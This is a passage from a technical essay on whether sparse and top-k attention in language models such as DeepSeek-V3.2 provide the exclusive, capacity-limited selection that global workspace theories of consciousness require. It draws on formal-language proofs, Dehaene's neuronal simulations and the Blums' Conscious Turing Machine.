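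where $H$ is the number of heads in the indexer. The query token supplies a query vector $q^I_{t,j}$ and a weight $w_{t,j}$ for each indexer head, and each earlier token supplies one key $k^I_s$. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose there are two indexer heads with weights 0.6 and 0.4, and their dot products with some token are 3 and −2. The second becomes 0, so the token's index score is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8.

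*AttentionIndex* (2026) points out that these queries and keys come from projections that the main attention does not use. A token can therefore have the highest attention score in some head and still get a weight of zero, because the softmax in step 4 excludes any token that the indexer ranks below 2,048 others.

The design is meant to reduce computation. At the end of a 128,000-token input, each head reads 2,048 tokens, about one in 64. The indexer still has to score all 128,000, but this takes little computation because it has few heads and uses low-precision arithmetic. Sharing the set across heads also improves efficiency, because all heads in DeepSeek-V3.2 read the same compressed vector for each token, so the hardware only has to fetch it once.

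DeepSeek did not train the model this way from the start. It took an existing model with dense attention, in which every query reads all earlier tokens, and added the indexer in two stages. In the first, it froze everything except the indexer and trained the indexer to imitate the dense attention. For each query, the target $p_t$ is the sum of the attention weights over all heads, rescaled to add up to one. The loss is

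$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(p_t \,\|\, \text{softmax}(I_t)\bigr)$$

where the Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the second distribution is from the first. This stage was short, at 1,000 steps and 2.1 billion tokens.

In the second stage, DeepSeek switched the selection on and trained all the parameters for 15,000 steps, on 943.7 billion tokens. The main model learned from the usual text-prediction loss. The indexer continued to learn only from the imitation loss, and DeepSeek blocked the gradients of that loss from reaching the rest of the model. No gradient has to pass through the top-k step. The resulting model performed about as well as its dense predecessor in DeepSeek's tests.

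In the second stage, the imitation loss covers only the selected tokens. If the indexer wrongly leaves a token out, it can correct the mistake only through what it learns from other tokens. The first stage is therefore important because it is the only time the indexer's target covers the whole input.

Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, tested parts of this recipe on a model with 10 billion parameters and a similar selector. In one run, they added the selector's own output to the layer's output and trained the selector only to help predict text. The model then did poorly at retrieving information from long inputs, because the selector had no direct training signal for choosing the relevant blocks. Adding the imitation loss gave a better balance. When they let gradients from that loss reach the rest of the model, training sometimes diverged within a few hundred steps.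 Even in stable runs, scores on short-input benchmarks slowly fell, which they attribute to the main attention becoming simpler and so easier to imitate. A short warm-up with dense attention also helped. Without it, the selector at first chose almost at random while the attention it was imitating changed quickly.

*LiteTopK* (Yin, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists DeepSeek-V4, Z.ai's GLM-5 family, Tencent's Hy-4-Preview, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and Meituan's LongCat-2.0 among the models built on DeepSeek's design. Some modify the design. According to *StreamIndex* (2026), DeepSeek-V4 first compresses every four tokens into one entry and then selects 512 or 1,024 entries per query. It also adds a window of recent tokens that every query can read without selection. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026) describes a successor with a hierarchical indexer.

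*Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) reports that in V4-Flash, the smaller version of DeepSeek-V4, 21 of the 41 layers that cover the whole input select 512 entries per query. The other 20 attend to all entries, each of which compresses 128 tokens. A token that one layer doesn't select can therefore still contribute to a summary that another layer uses.

### How widely these models share a selection

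In DeepSeek's original design, all the heads in a layer share one selection for each query, whereas in entmax each head has its own support. The architecture forces the heads to share a selection. Lai and colleagues let each group of heads choose separately, with a budget of 16 blocks of 128 tokens. All the groups they examined consistently chose the start of the input, as well as the query's own neighbourhood, which the design requires. They chose visibly different blocks from the distant text in between. The heads in DeepSeek's design still differ, because each computes its own weights over the shared set.

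Adjacent layers can select similar tokens even when no rule requires them to. Bai, Dong and colleagues (2026) found in *IndexCache* that adjacent layers of a 30-billion-parameter model shared 70 to 100% of their selected tokens, although each layer had its own indexer. They could remove three quarters of the indexers with little loss of quality by having the affected layers reuse an earlier layer's selection. According to *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026), GLM-5.2 shares indexers by design, with one for every four sparse-attention layers.

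Each query keeps its own selection of tokens. Yin and colleagues observed that neighbouring queries often select overlapping sets, and used this to speed up the computation. Their program merges the sets of several queries, loads the combined set once, and applies a mask so that each query reads only its own 2,048 tokens. Making the queries share one selection would have been simpler, but it would have changed what the model computes.

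The limit of 2,048 therefore applies to each query and does little to limit how many tokens the whole system reads. In a 128,000-token input, 64 queries with no overlap would together read every token. The overlap that Yin and colleagues found makes this unlikely for neighbouring queries, but the design does not rule it out for queries far apart. The cap would constrain the whole system more in an architecture where the $k$ winners write into one memory that every module reads.

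### Unique and averaging hard attention

*The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025) explains that the exponentials in softmax are difficult to analyse, so many proofs about transformers replace softmax with something simpler, such as hard attention. Theorists usually treat a transformer as a machine that accepts or rejects strings of symbols, and ask which sets of strings, called formal languages, it can recognise. They can then ask precisely whether selecting one winner expands or reduces what a network can compute.

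The number of winners in hard attention depends on how it handles ties. Unique hard attention always picks one position, either the leftmost or the rightmost of those with the highest score. Averaging hard attention splits the weight equally among all positions with the highest score. For the scores 2, 2, 0 and −1, the leftmost version gives (1, 0, 0, 0), the rightmost (0, 1, 0, 0) and the averaging version (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0). Entmax approaches averaging hard attention as $\alpha$ grows, and neither caps the number of winners.

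A strict rule of one winner per query prevents the network from pooling many weak pieces of evidence. For example, the language MAJORITY contains the strings of zeros and ones with at least as many ones as zeros. If every position has the same score, an averaging head with no cap on the number of winners returns the fraction of ones, and the next step only has to check whether it is at least a half. A unique hard attention head selects one position, so it returns a single symbol. Hao, Angluin and Frank (2022) proved in *Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers* that adding more heads and layers does not fix this, as long as their number does not grow with the length of the input. Unique hard attention transformers recognise only languages in AC⁰, the class that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can decide using AND, OR and NOT gates. MAJORITY and the language of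 correctly matched brackets of one type both lie outside AC⁰, but averaging hard attention transformers can recognise them.

Such results depend heavily on assumptions. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) lists several that change the outcome, such as numerical precision, masking and positional encodings (signals that mark each token's position). Hao and colleagues allow unlimited numerical precision, whereas Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2025), in *Unique Hard Attention*, studied transformers that store every number in a fixed number of bits, have no positional encodings and let each position attend only to earlier ones. Under those conditions, averaging loses its advantage. Combining their proofs with earlier work by Li and Cotterell, they showed that leftmost unique hard attention, averaging hard attention and softmax recognise the same languages,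 while rightmost unique hard attention recognises more.

The direction of the tie-break matters because it can supply information about order. If all earlier positions have the same score, rightmost attention selects the token just before the current one, while leftmost attention always selects the first token of the string. Rightmost attention can also imitate leftmost attention by first marking every position that has a match somewhere before it, then selecting the match that has no mark. The reverse is impossible because leftmost attention cannot find the previous token. Jerad and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why trained transformers struggle with a task that requires finding the most recent "write" instruction in a sequence. In practice, however, language models have positional information, which can favour recent tokens and so approximate the rightmost rule.

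The equivalence of softmax and leftmost hard attention is the more striking result for the comparison with a workspace. Leftmost hard attention gives every loser a weight of zero, while softmax in principle gives every position some weight, yet transformers using either one can recognise the same languages. This equivalence applies to whole transformers and does not mean that a softmax head can replace a hard head one for one. Matching the behaviour may take different parameters or more layers. The assumption of fixed precision also weakens the contrast, since rounding can turn a very small softmax weight into an exact zero. The proofs show what a transformer can compute with some setting of its parameters, not what training finds. Jerad and colleagues call training a unique hard attention transformer infeasible in practice because of the discrete choice.

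### When softmax can simulate hard attention

A more direct comparison asks whether softmax can reproduce the output of hard attention closely enough to do the same job. For one query with a single leader, the calculation is short. Suppose the leader is at least $\gamma$ ahead of each of the other $n - 1$ positions, and divide all the scores by a number $\tau$, called the temperature, before applying softmax. Each loser then has at most $e^{-\gamma/\tau}$ times the leader's weight, so

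$$\text{total weight of the losers} \;\le\; (n-1)\,e^{-\gamma/\tau}$$

In the four-score example, multiplying the scores by about 9.2 gives the leader 99% of the weight. Against 9,999 rivals, softmax requires a lead of 13.8, so the scores must be multiplied by 13.8 if the actual lead is 1, and by 1,380 if it is 0.01. *On the Computational Hardness of Transformers* (2026) uses the same method in its proofs, multiplying the queries by a factor of order $\log n$ when the lead is large enough.

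A fixed transformer cannot adjust this factor as its input grows. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (Yang, Strobl and colleagues, 2024) traces the difficulty to a result Michael Hahn proved in 2020. If the parameters do not depend on the input length $n$, the positional encodings stay bounded and the other operations are suitably smooth, then changing one input symbol changes any output of a softmax transformer by at most an amount proportional to $1/n$. The scores stay within a fixed range, so no position can keep a large share of the weight as the number of positions grows. In a hard attention transformer, changing one symbol can change the winner, which can change the output by a fixed amount regardless of input length.

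To simulate hard attention at every length, then, softmax has to break one of these conditions. Yang and colleagues list four ways: lower the temperature as the input grows, let the positional encodings grow, round intermediate results, or use a form of layer normalization (a step that rescales each vector) that can magnify small differences. They work out the first two. For averaging hard attention, they proved that softmax with the same parameters can bring the final output within any chosen error that shrinks no faster than a power of $1/n$, provided that

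$$\frac{1}{\tau(n)} \text{ is of order } \frac{1}{\gamma(n)} \log \frac{n\,x_{\max}(n)}{\gamma(n)}$$

Here $\gamma(n)$ is the smallest gap between the top score and any lower one over all inputs of length $n$, and $x_{\max}(n)$ is the largest number in the input vectors, or 1 if they are all smaller than 1. The formula resembles the one-query calculation but has extra terms because errors build up from layer to layer.

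At any temperature, softmax splits weight equally between tied positions, as averaging hard attention does. To imitate unique hard attention, Yang and colleagues add a small bonus that depends on position. For the rightmost version, they replace each score $s_j$ with $s_j + j/2n$ and then scale up the result. The bonus separates tied positions but is at most $1/2$, so it cannot overturn a lead of 1.

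The losing positions still have positive weights, so their values leak into the average. But when the values are 1 for true and 0 for false, the next part of the network can remove the leakage completely. Yang and colleagues use a small feed-forward network that maps anything up to 0.25 to exactly 0 and anything from 0.75 up to exactly 1. If the attention output should be 0 and leakage makes it 0.03, this network changes it back to 0. Values that can be any number can't be rounded this way, so some error remains.

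## The case that workspace selection needs exact exclusion

A little leakage does no harm in a proof about formal languages, but a global workspace has to keep losing contents out. The argument that only exact zeros can do this has three premises and a conclusion:

- A content is either in the workspace or out of it.
- Softmax attention gives every content a positive weight, so every content is partly in.
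- A weight of zero removes a content's direct contribution to the output.
- So only a rule that can give exact zeros performs selection in the theory's sense.

Workspace theorists have stated the all-or-nothing premise themselves. Dehaene and Naccache allow contents to vary in intensity but treat their presence as all-or-nothing. *Apophatic science*, a paper on computational models of consciousness, quotes Dehaene as calling "conscious" whichever representation wins the competition for the workspace. The rest of the argument is reconstructed from the formulas. Softmax weights are positive, and a zero weight removes a value vector from the average. The conclusion also depends on interpreting a positive weight as putting a content "partly in" a workspace.

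The best support for that interpretation comes from changing a losing content. Suppose the last position in the four-score example gets a different value vector while the scores stay the same. The output changes under softmax, which gives that position a weight of 0.026, but stays exactly the same under sparsemax, whatever the new vector is. If being in the workspace means affecting what other processes receive from it, then under softmax every content is in the workspace.

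Counting softmax weights below some cutoff, such as 0.05, as absent does not remove their value vectors from the average. Deleting those positions would remove them, but then the cutoff would make the selection, and the combined rule would produce exact zeros. This argument covers only what a head passes on directly, since a losing content can also reach the output by other routes.

### How the neuronal models arrive at one winner

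Some of the evidence that contents are either in or out of the workspace comes from the attentional blink, in which people often miss the second of two targets that appear in quick succession. In a lecture, Dehaene (2026) presented an experiment he and Claire Sergent published in 2005. Participants identified the first target and rated the visibility of the second on a scale from nothing to everything. The scale allowed partial visibility, but the ratings formed two clusters, seen and not seen.

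The neuronal models explain such results by inhibition between rivals. *A neuronal model of a global workspace in effortful cognitive tasks* (Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux, 1998) simulated the Stroop task, in which a colour word appears in ink of a different colour. The network had four units each for word inputs, ink-colour inputs and naming responses. The connections from words to names were stronger than those from colours to names, because people read words more often than they name colours.

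When the task was to read the word, the word's naming response became active faster and more strongly than the colour's. Lateral inhibition, the suppression of one unit by its rivals, quickly extinguished the colour's response, without any help from the workspace units. Naming the ink colour was harder because the weaker input had to win. The network made a series of errors, and then its workspace activity varied for about 30 trials before settling into a pattern that amplified the colour units and suppressed the word units.

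Dehaene and colleagues assume that the workspace is so densely interconnected that only one representation can be active in it at a time, whereas several can coexist in the specialised processors. However, the units in their simulation never reach zero, so it supports exact exclusion less strongly than this assumption suggests. Each unit passes its net input through a sigmoid, which returns a number strictly between 0 and 1. A net input of −6, for instance, gives an activity of about 0.0025. They describe the losing response in the Stroop task as extinguished, but it still had some activity, much as a losing position has some weight under softmax.

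The 2005 simulation supports the argument better, because its neurons fire only when their voltage reaches a threshold. A neuron that stays below the threshold contributes exactly nothing to the neurons it connects to. During ignition, inhibition pushed the rival neurons further from their threshold. Dehaene and Changeux report that in an earlier simulation, which they published with Sergent in 2003, this inhibition prevented two global representations from being active at once. When two stimuli came in quick succession, the second could fail to ignite, as in the attentional blink.

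Which representation wins can depend on timing. Because the 2005 simulation was deterministic, Dehaene and Changeux could replay a run in which one representation had ignited spontaneously, this time adding a stimulus for a rival representation just before the ignition. The stimulus triggered ignition normally, and the spontaneous ignition did not occur. When they disabled the top-down connections, ignition disappeared and activity lasted only as long as the stimulus.

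In these models, feedback and inhibition thus produce a single winner over time, whereas sparsemax and top-k compute their zero weights in one step.

### A tournament with one winner

The Conscious Turing Machine is a mathematical model of a global workspace by two theoretical computer scientists, Lenore and Manuel Blum. They intend it as a simple model of consciousness, not of the brain, and argue that a machine built this way would be conscious. That claim is contentious, but the machine is useful here because its competition has an exact definition. As Blum and Blum (2024), in *AI Consciousness is Inevitable*, describe it, the competition goes through four steps:

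1. Each of $2^{24}$ processors, about 17 million, submits a chunk. A chunk contains a short message and a positive or negative number, its value, which indicates how important the processor takes the message to be. The chunk's intensity starts as the size of this number, ignoring the sign.
2. The chunks meet in pairs at the lowest level of a binary tree. A random draw decides which one moves up.
3. The loser drops out, and the winner's intensity becomes the sum of both intensities. The winners then meet in pairs at the next level.
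4. After 24 rounds, one chunk reaches short-term memory, which has room for only one. The machine broadcasts it to all the processors.

A new competition starts at every tick of the machine's clock. If chunks $C_1$ and $C_2$ meet, the first one wins with probability

$$\frac{f(C_1)}{f(C_1) + f(C_2)}$$

where $f$ is a non-negative number that depends on the chunk, in the simplest case its intensity. Blum and Blum (2021), in *A Theory of Consciousness from a Theoretical Computer Science Perspective*, give simplicity as one reason for admitting only one chunk. The other is to make all the processors focus on the same information.

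Suppose there are only three chunks, A, B and C, with intensities of 6, 3 and 1, and a fourth place in the tree is empty. A meets B and wins with probability 6/9. Whichever of them wins moves up with an intensity of 9. C has no opponent, so it moves up with an intensity of 1. In the final, the winner of the first match beats C with probability 9/10. The chances of reaching short-term memory are therefore

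$$A: \tfrac{6}{9} \cdot \tfrac{9}{10} = 0.6, \qquad B: \tfrac{3}{9} \cdot \tfrac{9}{10} = 0.3, \qquad C: \tfrac{1}{10} = 0.1$$

These chances are proportional to the original intensities, and Blum and Blum state a theorem that this holds for any number of chunks, wherever they start in the tree. The result depends on adding the intensities. If the winner of A and B entered the final with only its own intensity, 6 for A or 3 for B, C's chance would rise to about 0.18 merely because it had no opponent in the first round.

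The distribution over candidates is graded, with 60% on chunk A, 30% on B and 10% on C. But at each tick, short-term memory holds one whole chunk, never a mixture, and the messages in the other two are not broadcast.

Sampled hard attention, the method from the early image-captioning network, works the same way. If three positions have scores of 1.79, 1.10 and 0, softmax gives them weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A sampling head draws one position with these probabilities and passes on only its value vector. An ordinary softmax head with the same scores returns the mixture $0.6\,v_A + 0.3\,v_B + 0.1\,v_C$ every time, which a sampling head matches only on average over many draws. Setting $f = e^{s}$ in the tournament gives exactly the softmax probabilities, so the tournament is one way to sample from softmax. The Conscious Turing Machine makes one draw per tick for the whole system, whereas a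 sampling head makes a separate draw for each query.

### Graded weights and exclusive outcomes

The tournament shows that the argument's premise about softmax fails to separate the weights from how they are used. Softmax attention lets every content partly in because it uses the weights to average the contents. If the same weights are used as selection probabilities instead, one content gets in and the others stay out, even though none of the weights is zero.

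A defender of exact zeros can reply that they reappear after the draw, because once a sampling head has chosen A, it applies weights of 1, 0 and 0 to the three value vectors. This is right, but it supports only the narrower claim that if a head forms its output as a weighted sum, the weights that multiply the contents must include exact zeros. It does not show that the function that scores the candidates must produce them. Exact zeros also do not guarantee a single winner, since sparsemax blends the values of all the positions in its support.

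Ignition is similar. In Dehaene and Changeux's simulation, a near-threshold stimulus triggered ignition on only some trials, but the outcome of each trial tended to be all or nothing.

*A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Consciousness* (2020), Blum and Blum's first paper on the machine, included a deterministic version of the competition. They came to prefer the probabilistic version because of cases such as one where two chunks have values of 1,024 and 1,025, all the others have a value of 1, and nothing changes for a while. A rule that always picks the highest value would broadcast the 1,025 chunk throughout and never the 1,024 chunk. They found this unacceptable, and the deterministic workarounds they tried became very complicated. Hard attention that always takes the top score behaves the same way.

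Exact zeros do appear among the machine's probabilities, but only at an extreme. In the general version,

$$f = \text{intensity} + d \cdot \text{mood}$$

where mood starts as the chunk's value, sign included, and $d$ is a constant between −1 and 1, which Blum and Blum call the machine's disposition. Suppose the values of A, B and C are 6, −3 and 1. With $d = 0$, the chances are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 as before. With $d = 1$, the three values of $f$ are 12, 0 and 2, so B can never win. Blum and Blum call a machine with this setting manic, because it broadcasts only what is positive as long as anything is. At $d = -1$, only negative chunks can win, and they compare this to severe depression.

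The machine is not perfectly exclusive either. It adds up moods along the way, as it does intensities, so the winner arrives with the totals for all the chunks that entered. In the example, these are an intensity of 10 and a mood of 4. Without B, both would have been 7. Every processor receives these totals with the winning message and can divide them by the number of processors to get averages. The machine therefore fails a strict exclusion condition, because B's value still affects the broadcast after its message has been dropped. Blum and Blum added this feature on purpose to give the processors some context. A more sensible condition would exclude the losing message but allow a summary statistic.

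### Whether a weight of 0.001 is as good as zero

The argument may seem to overstate the importance of tiny weights. If all value vectors have about the same length, a position with a weight of 0.001 moves the output by about a thousandth of that length. Many language models store numbers in a 16-bit format with fewer than three decimal digits of precision, and rounding can erase a change that small. The neurons in the 1998 simulation also never reached zero. Even Dehaene and Naccache, who insist on all-or-nothing presence, attribute high-level conscious thought to a continuous neural system that behaves in an all-or-none way.

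This is a good objection for one position with an ordinary value vector. It is weaker when the vector is unusually long, because a position's contribution is its weight times its value vector. A vector 100 times longer than the rest, with a weight of 0.001, contributes as much as a typical vector with a weight of 0.1. A weight of zero removes the contribution entirely, whatever the vector's length.

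Small weights can also add up. If 500 positions have a weight of 0.001 each, together they take half the total, and this share can grow as the input gets longer. The effect depends on what the positions contain. When their value vectors all point the same way, they move the output as far as a single position with a weight of 0.5. When the vectors have the same length and are at right angles to one another, they partly cancel, and the combined contribution is only

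$$0.001 \times \sqrt{500} \approx 0.022$$

times the length of one vector. So the reply has most force when the losers have something in common, such as 500 mentions of the same wrong name. Sparsemax doesn't automatically prevent this, since it too divides the weight among tied positions.

The same thing happens to probabilities, and it spoils Blum and Blum's own example. They say that the chunks with values of 1,024 and 1,025 would each win about half the time, because the other values are negligible. But the machine has $2^{24}$ processors. If all the others submit chunks with a value of 1, their intensities add up to about 16.8 million, and the chance that either leader wins is

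$$\frac{2{,}049}{16{,}777{,}214 + 2{,}049} \approx 0.00012$$

or about one tick in 8,200. For the example to work, the other values would have to be far smaller or exactly zero. Under softmax attention, a crowd like this would dilute the leaders in every output. In the tournament it takes nearly all their turns, although each broadcast still carries only one message.

Blum and Blum discuss the limiting case in which all chunks have equal intensity, so chunks enter and leave short-term memory at random. They describe the machine as seemingly unconscious because it has lost anything like sustained attention. Every tick has exactly one winner, but nothing keeps that winner in place for the next tick the way feedback does during ignition.

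## The case that exact zeros only sharpen a choice local to each query

Blum and Blum's machine runs one competition per tick, and every processor receives the result. An attention head runs as many competitions as it has queries. Its scores form a grid, with a row for each query and a column for each position that a query might read, and the attention function converts the rows into weights one at a time. This is equally true of softmax, sparsemax, entmax, top-k and hard attention. If $i$ and $j$ are different queries, and $a$ and $b$ are any two positions, then

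$$\frac{\partial p_{ia}}{\partial s_{jb}} = 0$$

Raising a position's score for one query can reduce the weight that query gives to other positions, but it doesn't affect any other query's weights. Replacing softmax therefore changes how each query divides its weight, but not how many separate choices the layer makes.

For a workspace, the columns of the attention matrix matter more than the rows. A content loses throughout a head only if its whole column is zero, meaning it gets no weight from any query. It loses throughout a layer only if this happens in every head. A function applied to each row separately does not constrain the columns.

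*From Cognition to Computation* (Zhao, Xu and Gao, 2024), which compares human attention with transformers, describes a well-known experiment in which people watched a video and counted basketball passes. Half of them failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the scene, because following the ball used up capacity they needed for noticing anything else. In a transformer, one head can put all its weight on the ball while the next puts all its weight on the gorilla, so even heads that are as selective as possible don't compete for shared capacity.

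### Sparse rows and full columns

Suppose four queries use hard attention to choose among the same four earlier positions. Their weights could form either of these grids:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0&0\\ 0&1&0&0\\ 0&0&1&0\\ 0&0&0&1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0&1&0&0\\ 0&1&0&0\\ 0&1&0&0\\ 0&1&0&0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each grid has 12 zeros out of 16, the most possible when every row must sum to one. In grid A, every position gets weight from at least one query, so the head as a whole excludes nothing. In grid B, three positions get no weight from any query. Both grids have the same proportion of zeros, so we can't tell from that proportion whether the queries share a selection. Queries can also share a selection without any zeros. If softmax gave all four queries the weights 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, they would have identical priorities.

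Sharpening can even reduce the overlap between queries. Suppose softmax gives one query the weights (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) and another (0.3, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1). Their overlap, the sum of the smaller weight at each position, is 90%. With the same scores, sparsemax returns about (0.64, 0.36, 0, 0) and (0.36, 0.64, 0, 0), and the overlap drops to 71%. Hard attention selects a different position for each query, so the overlap is zero. But if two queries give the most weight to the same position and differ only in their other weights, hard attention makes them identical.

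However, all the queries in a head come from one learned matrix, so training can give them similar preferences, and each layer's output affects the scores in the next. Lai and colleagues found that all the groups of heads they examined selected the start of the input. A trained transformer may therefore have something close to a shared selection. But this agreement would have to come from the scores, and it could arise under softmax too.

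### Covering a long input

The same gap between rows and columns appears in large models. In *DeepSeek-V3.2*, each query reads 2,048 of up to 131,072 tokens, or 1.6%, yet 64 queries that chose no tokens in common would cover them all. If $q$ queries each choose $k$ tokens from an input of $n$, the number of different tokens they read can range from $k$ to the smaller of $qk$ and $n$. A workspace with $k$ places would keep that number at $k$ across all the queries.

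Different queries' choices will realistically overlap, which slows their coverage of the input but does not by itself limit it. Queries that chose at random would together read 63.5% of the input after 64 choices and 99% after 293. Real neighbouring queries overlap much more than random ones. Suppose each query kept 95% of the previous query's tokens and replaced the other 102 or so with tokens that no query had chosen yet. The queries would still cover the whole input after about 1,260 replacements, which is less than 1% of the queries in a full-length input.

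### Critics who find no common bottleneck

Several assessments of language models conclude that their attention involves no real competition. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, a framework for assessing whether AI systems are conscious, accept that attention weights information by relevance. They object that the model computes these weights for all tokens in parallel, in a single pass. They also object that representations do not compete for a limited resource, attention does not shift over time, and no bottleneck forces a selection. None of these objections depends on softmax's positive weights. If every query selected exactly one token, the model would still make all the selections in parallel. The paper adds that recent evidence of a small, capacity-limited set of representations inside language models complicates its verdict.

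van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, report what Butlin and colleagues concluded in 2023 about the residual stream as a candidate workspace. The case was weak, because the stream is not a clear bottleneck and the transformer has no genuine recurrence or broadcast back to modules. Since van Duijn and colleagues are relaying this assessment, the two works amount to one judgement. Their own summary table calls the question "debated" for a language model alone. It puts agent systems closer to a workspace, because a shared memory buffer can supply their perception, planning and action modules. Exact zeros do little to answer the 2023 objection. They restrict what a position reads from other positions, but the residual stream keeps its full width.

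*Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (Butlin, Long et al., 2025) sets out the general method of deriving indicators from theories. Butlin, Shiller and colleagues are more specific in *Consciousness and cognitive access in LLMs* (2026). They ask for a workspace of limited capacity, which entails both a bottleneck and a selective attention mechanism. Sparse attention is a plausible candidate for the selective mechanism, but a separate choice for each query does not create the bottleneck.

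They also distinguish a set of representations that a model can report and reason with from a unified stream of them. In a stream, shared mechanisms control what enters, and the current contents influence what comes next. In a mere set, representations could become available through independent mechanisms and have little influence on one another. Attention rows that select independently would fit the description of a mere set, however sparse they are. Butlin, Shiller and colleagues see signs of a stream in language models but do not find the evidence conclusive, partly because nobody has explained how information enters the supposed workspace.

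Zhao and colleagues give a different reason, which is that human attention has to select because human capacity is limited, whereas a transformer with enough computing power can process its whole input in parallel. They conclude that transformer attention extracts relationships from context rather than dealing with a processing limit. Top-k attention weakens this contrast. DeepSeek limited each query to 2,048 tokens because attending to all of them took a lot of computation. The model now has a processing limit and a selection mechanism to deal with it, but the limit applies to each query separately.

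Other assessments contain less detail about the mechanism. The philosopher David Chalmers (2023), in *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?*, notes that many people have found no global workspace in standard language models, and doubts that an AI system needs a limited-capacity workspace to be conscious. Tait, Rode and Bensemann (2026) applied six markers to current models in *Evaluating Global Workspace Markers in Contemporary LLM Systems* and found at most partial evidence of workspace dynamics in the base models. Unusually, they list "coordinated selection" separately from limited capacity.

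### One selection for all heads

DeepSeek's selector makes one choice per query for all the heads in a layer, so the premise that each head chooses separately no longer holds for all models.

Sharing one set of selected tokens across heads can override what individual heads would have chosen. *A Preliminary Study on the Promises and Challenges of Native Top-k Sparse* (2025) compared the selector's choices with each head's exact top-k set on a benchmark with inputs up to 128,000 tokens long. The overlap averaged about 60%, so roughly 40% of the tokens that a typical head ranked highest were missing from the shared set. That gap reflects both disagreement between heads and the selector's errors in imitating them, so it does not measure the effect of sharing alone. Still, the heads have to work from a common list that differs substantially from their own rankings, which is a bigger change than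 replacing softmax with sparsemax in each head would make.

Each head still computes its own weights over the 2,048 candidates. If there were 32 heads, each could put nearly all its weight on a different group of 64 tokens, together using the whole list. The heads would then share a support but pass on 32 different mixtures, whereas a workspace sends the same content to all its receivers. Each query also gets its own list.

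### One selection for several layers

Reusing a selection across layers widens it further. Bai and colleagues showed that a 47-layer model could do without three quarters of its selectors, but it mattered which ones they removed. They started with a selector in every layer and tried removing each in turn, except the first. They made the removal that gave the lowest text-prediction loss, then repeated the search. The first 20 or so removals did little harm, but those after the 35th did more. Removing selectors at regular intervals worked worse unless they also trained the model for it.

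Their training method comes closer to a common competition. Each remaining selector serves its own layer and the next $m$ layers, and learns to imitate the attention in all of them. Bai and colleagues proved that this gives the same gradient as imitating the average:

$$\bar{p}_t = \frac{1}{m+1} \sum_{r=0}^{m} p_t^{(\ell + r)}$$

Here $p_t^{(\ell+r)}$ is the attention distribution for query $t$ in layer $\ell + r$, averaged over that layer's heads. Suppose a selector serves four layers. One token has a weight of 0.04 in the first layer and zero in the others, while another has a weight of 0.02 in all four. Their averages are 0.01 and 0.02, so the second token ranks higher. If only one place is left, the first token is excluded even from the layer where it had twice the second token's weight. Because the layers share a limited list, a token is more likely to be selected if several of them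 give it weight.

According to *Multi-layer Indexer*, the methods TidalDecode and Kascade also reuse selections across layers, even in models that have no separate selector like DeepSeek's.

The formula averages over heads and layers but not over queries, so the subscript $t$ remains and each query still has its own selection under sharing. The following table gives the number of selections in a 47-layer model, assuming 32 heads per layer and an input of 131,072 tokens. The third row assumes that 12 selectors remain, and the last row is hypothetical.

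| Who shares a selection | Selections for the whole input | Selections for one new token |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody: each head chooses | about 197 million | 1,504 |
| All heads in a layer | about 6.2 million | 47 |
| All heads in about four layers | about 1.6 million | 12 |
| All heads in all layers | 131,072 | 1 |

The critical layers in Bai and colleagues' search suggest that a model would perform worse if it reached the last row, at least without training to do so. Even there, it would make 131,072 selections across the whole input.

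### One query at a time

The most serious reply to the locality argument is based on the last column of the table. A language model generating text computes one new position at a time. It has stored the keys and values of all earlier positions, so it computes queries only for the newest position. If every head and layer shared one selection, the model would make one choice per token, much as the Conscious Turing Machine makes one per tick.

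The reply also applies to reading a prompt. Hardware normally processes a prompt's tokens together, but no token can attend to a later one, so processing them one by one would give the same results apart from rounding. Each row can therefore count as a moment. Grid A then describes a system that selects four contents in succession, and a workspace is supposed to change its contents over time. It also wouldn't matter that 64 queries can cover a whole input, since a workspace with 2,048 places could work through 131,072 contents in 64 steps.

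It is hard to tell from the architecture whether rows are moments or separate processes. Butlin, Shiller and colleagues similarly leave open whether each pass through a model would be conscious separately or whether experience would extend across tokens in one stream. Reading rows as moments requires them to have an order, though. In Correia and colleagues' translation models, words in the source sentence attended to one another in both directions. No sequence of single steps would reproduce that computation, so those queries have to count as simultaneous.

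Even in a model that reads from left to right, the moments are unlike the ticks of a workspace, because the newest position reads the results of selections that earlier positions made separately. Suppose the newest position selects token B and gives token A a weight of zero, but B put half its weight on A in an earlier layer. B's stored value in the current layer can then carry some of A's content. The newest position may read 2,048 such tokens, each with up to 2,048 selections in the layer below, for a total of up to about 4.2 million indirect connections. In principle, that is enough to reach every token in the input many times over.

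A transformer's earlier contents also remain available in a way that a workspace's do not. Dehaene and Naccache point out that all past tokens, however distant, are equally and jointly available to a language model's attention, and they expect this to give it a very different sense of time from an animal's. A rejected token can win at the next step, just as a chunk that loses the Blums' tournament can win at a later tick. But in a workspace with one place, the new winner displaces the old one, whereas a transformer keeps what it computed at every earlier position, and the newest query can read thousands of those results together.

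Butlin, Shiller and colleagues require that the current state of the workspace influence what enters it next. In a transformer, this influence is also limited. A position's choice in layer 10 can depend on what earlier positions computed in layers 1 to 9, but not directly on what they computed in layer 30. Later layers can influence the next position's earlier layers only through the token the model generates. Dehaene and Naccache count this as a dynamic loop, and it does let one selection affect the next. But later layers have no such influence while the model is reading a prompt, because the next token is already fixed.

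## The case that selection can arise without exact zeros

Each transformer layer starts from the output of the one before, so selection can build up over several layers instead of happening inside a single attention head. Each layer can move the residual stream a little further towards one content and away from competing contents. A content could then lose decisively even though every attention weight was positive.

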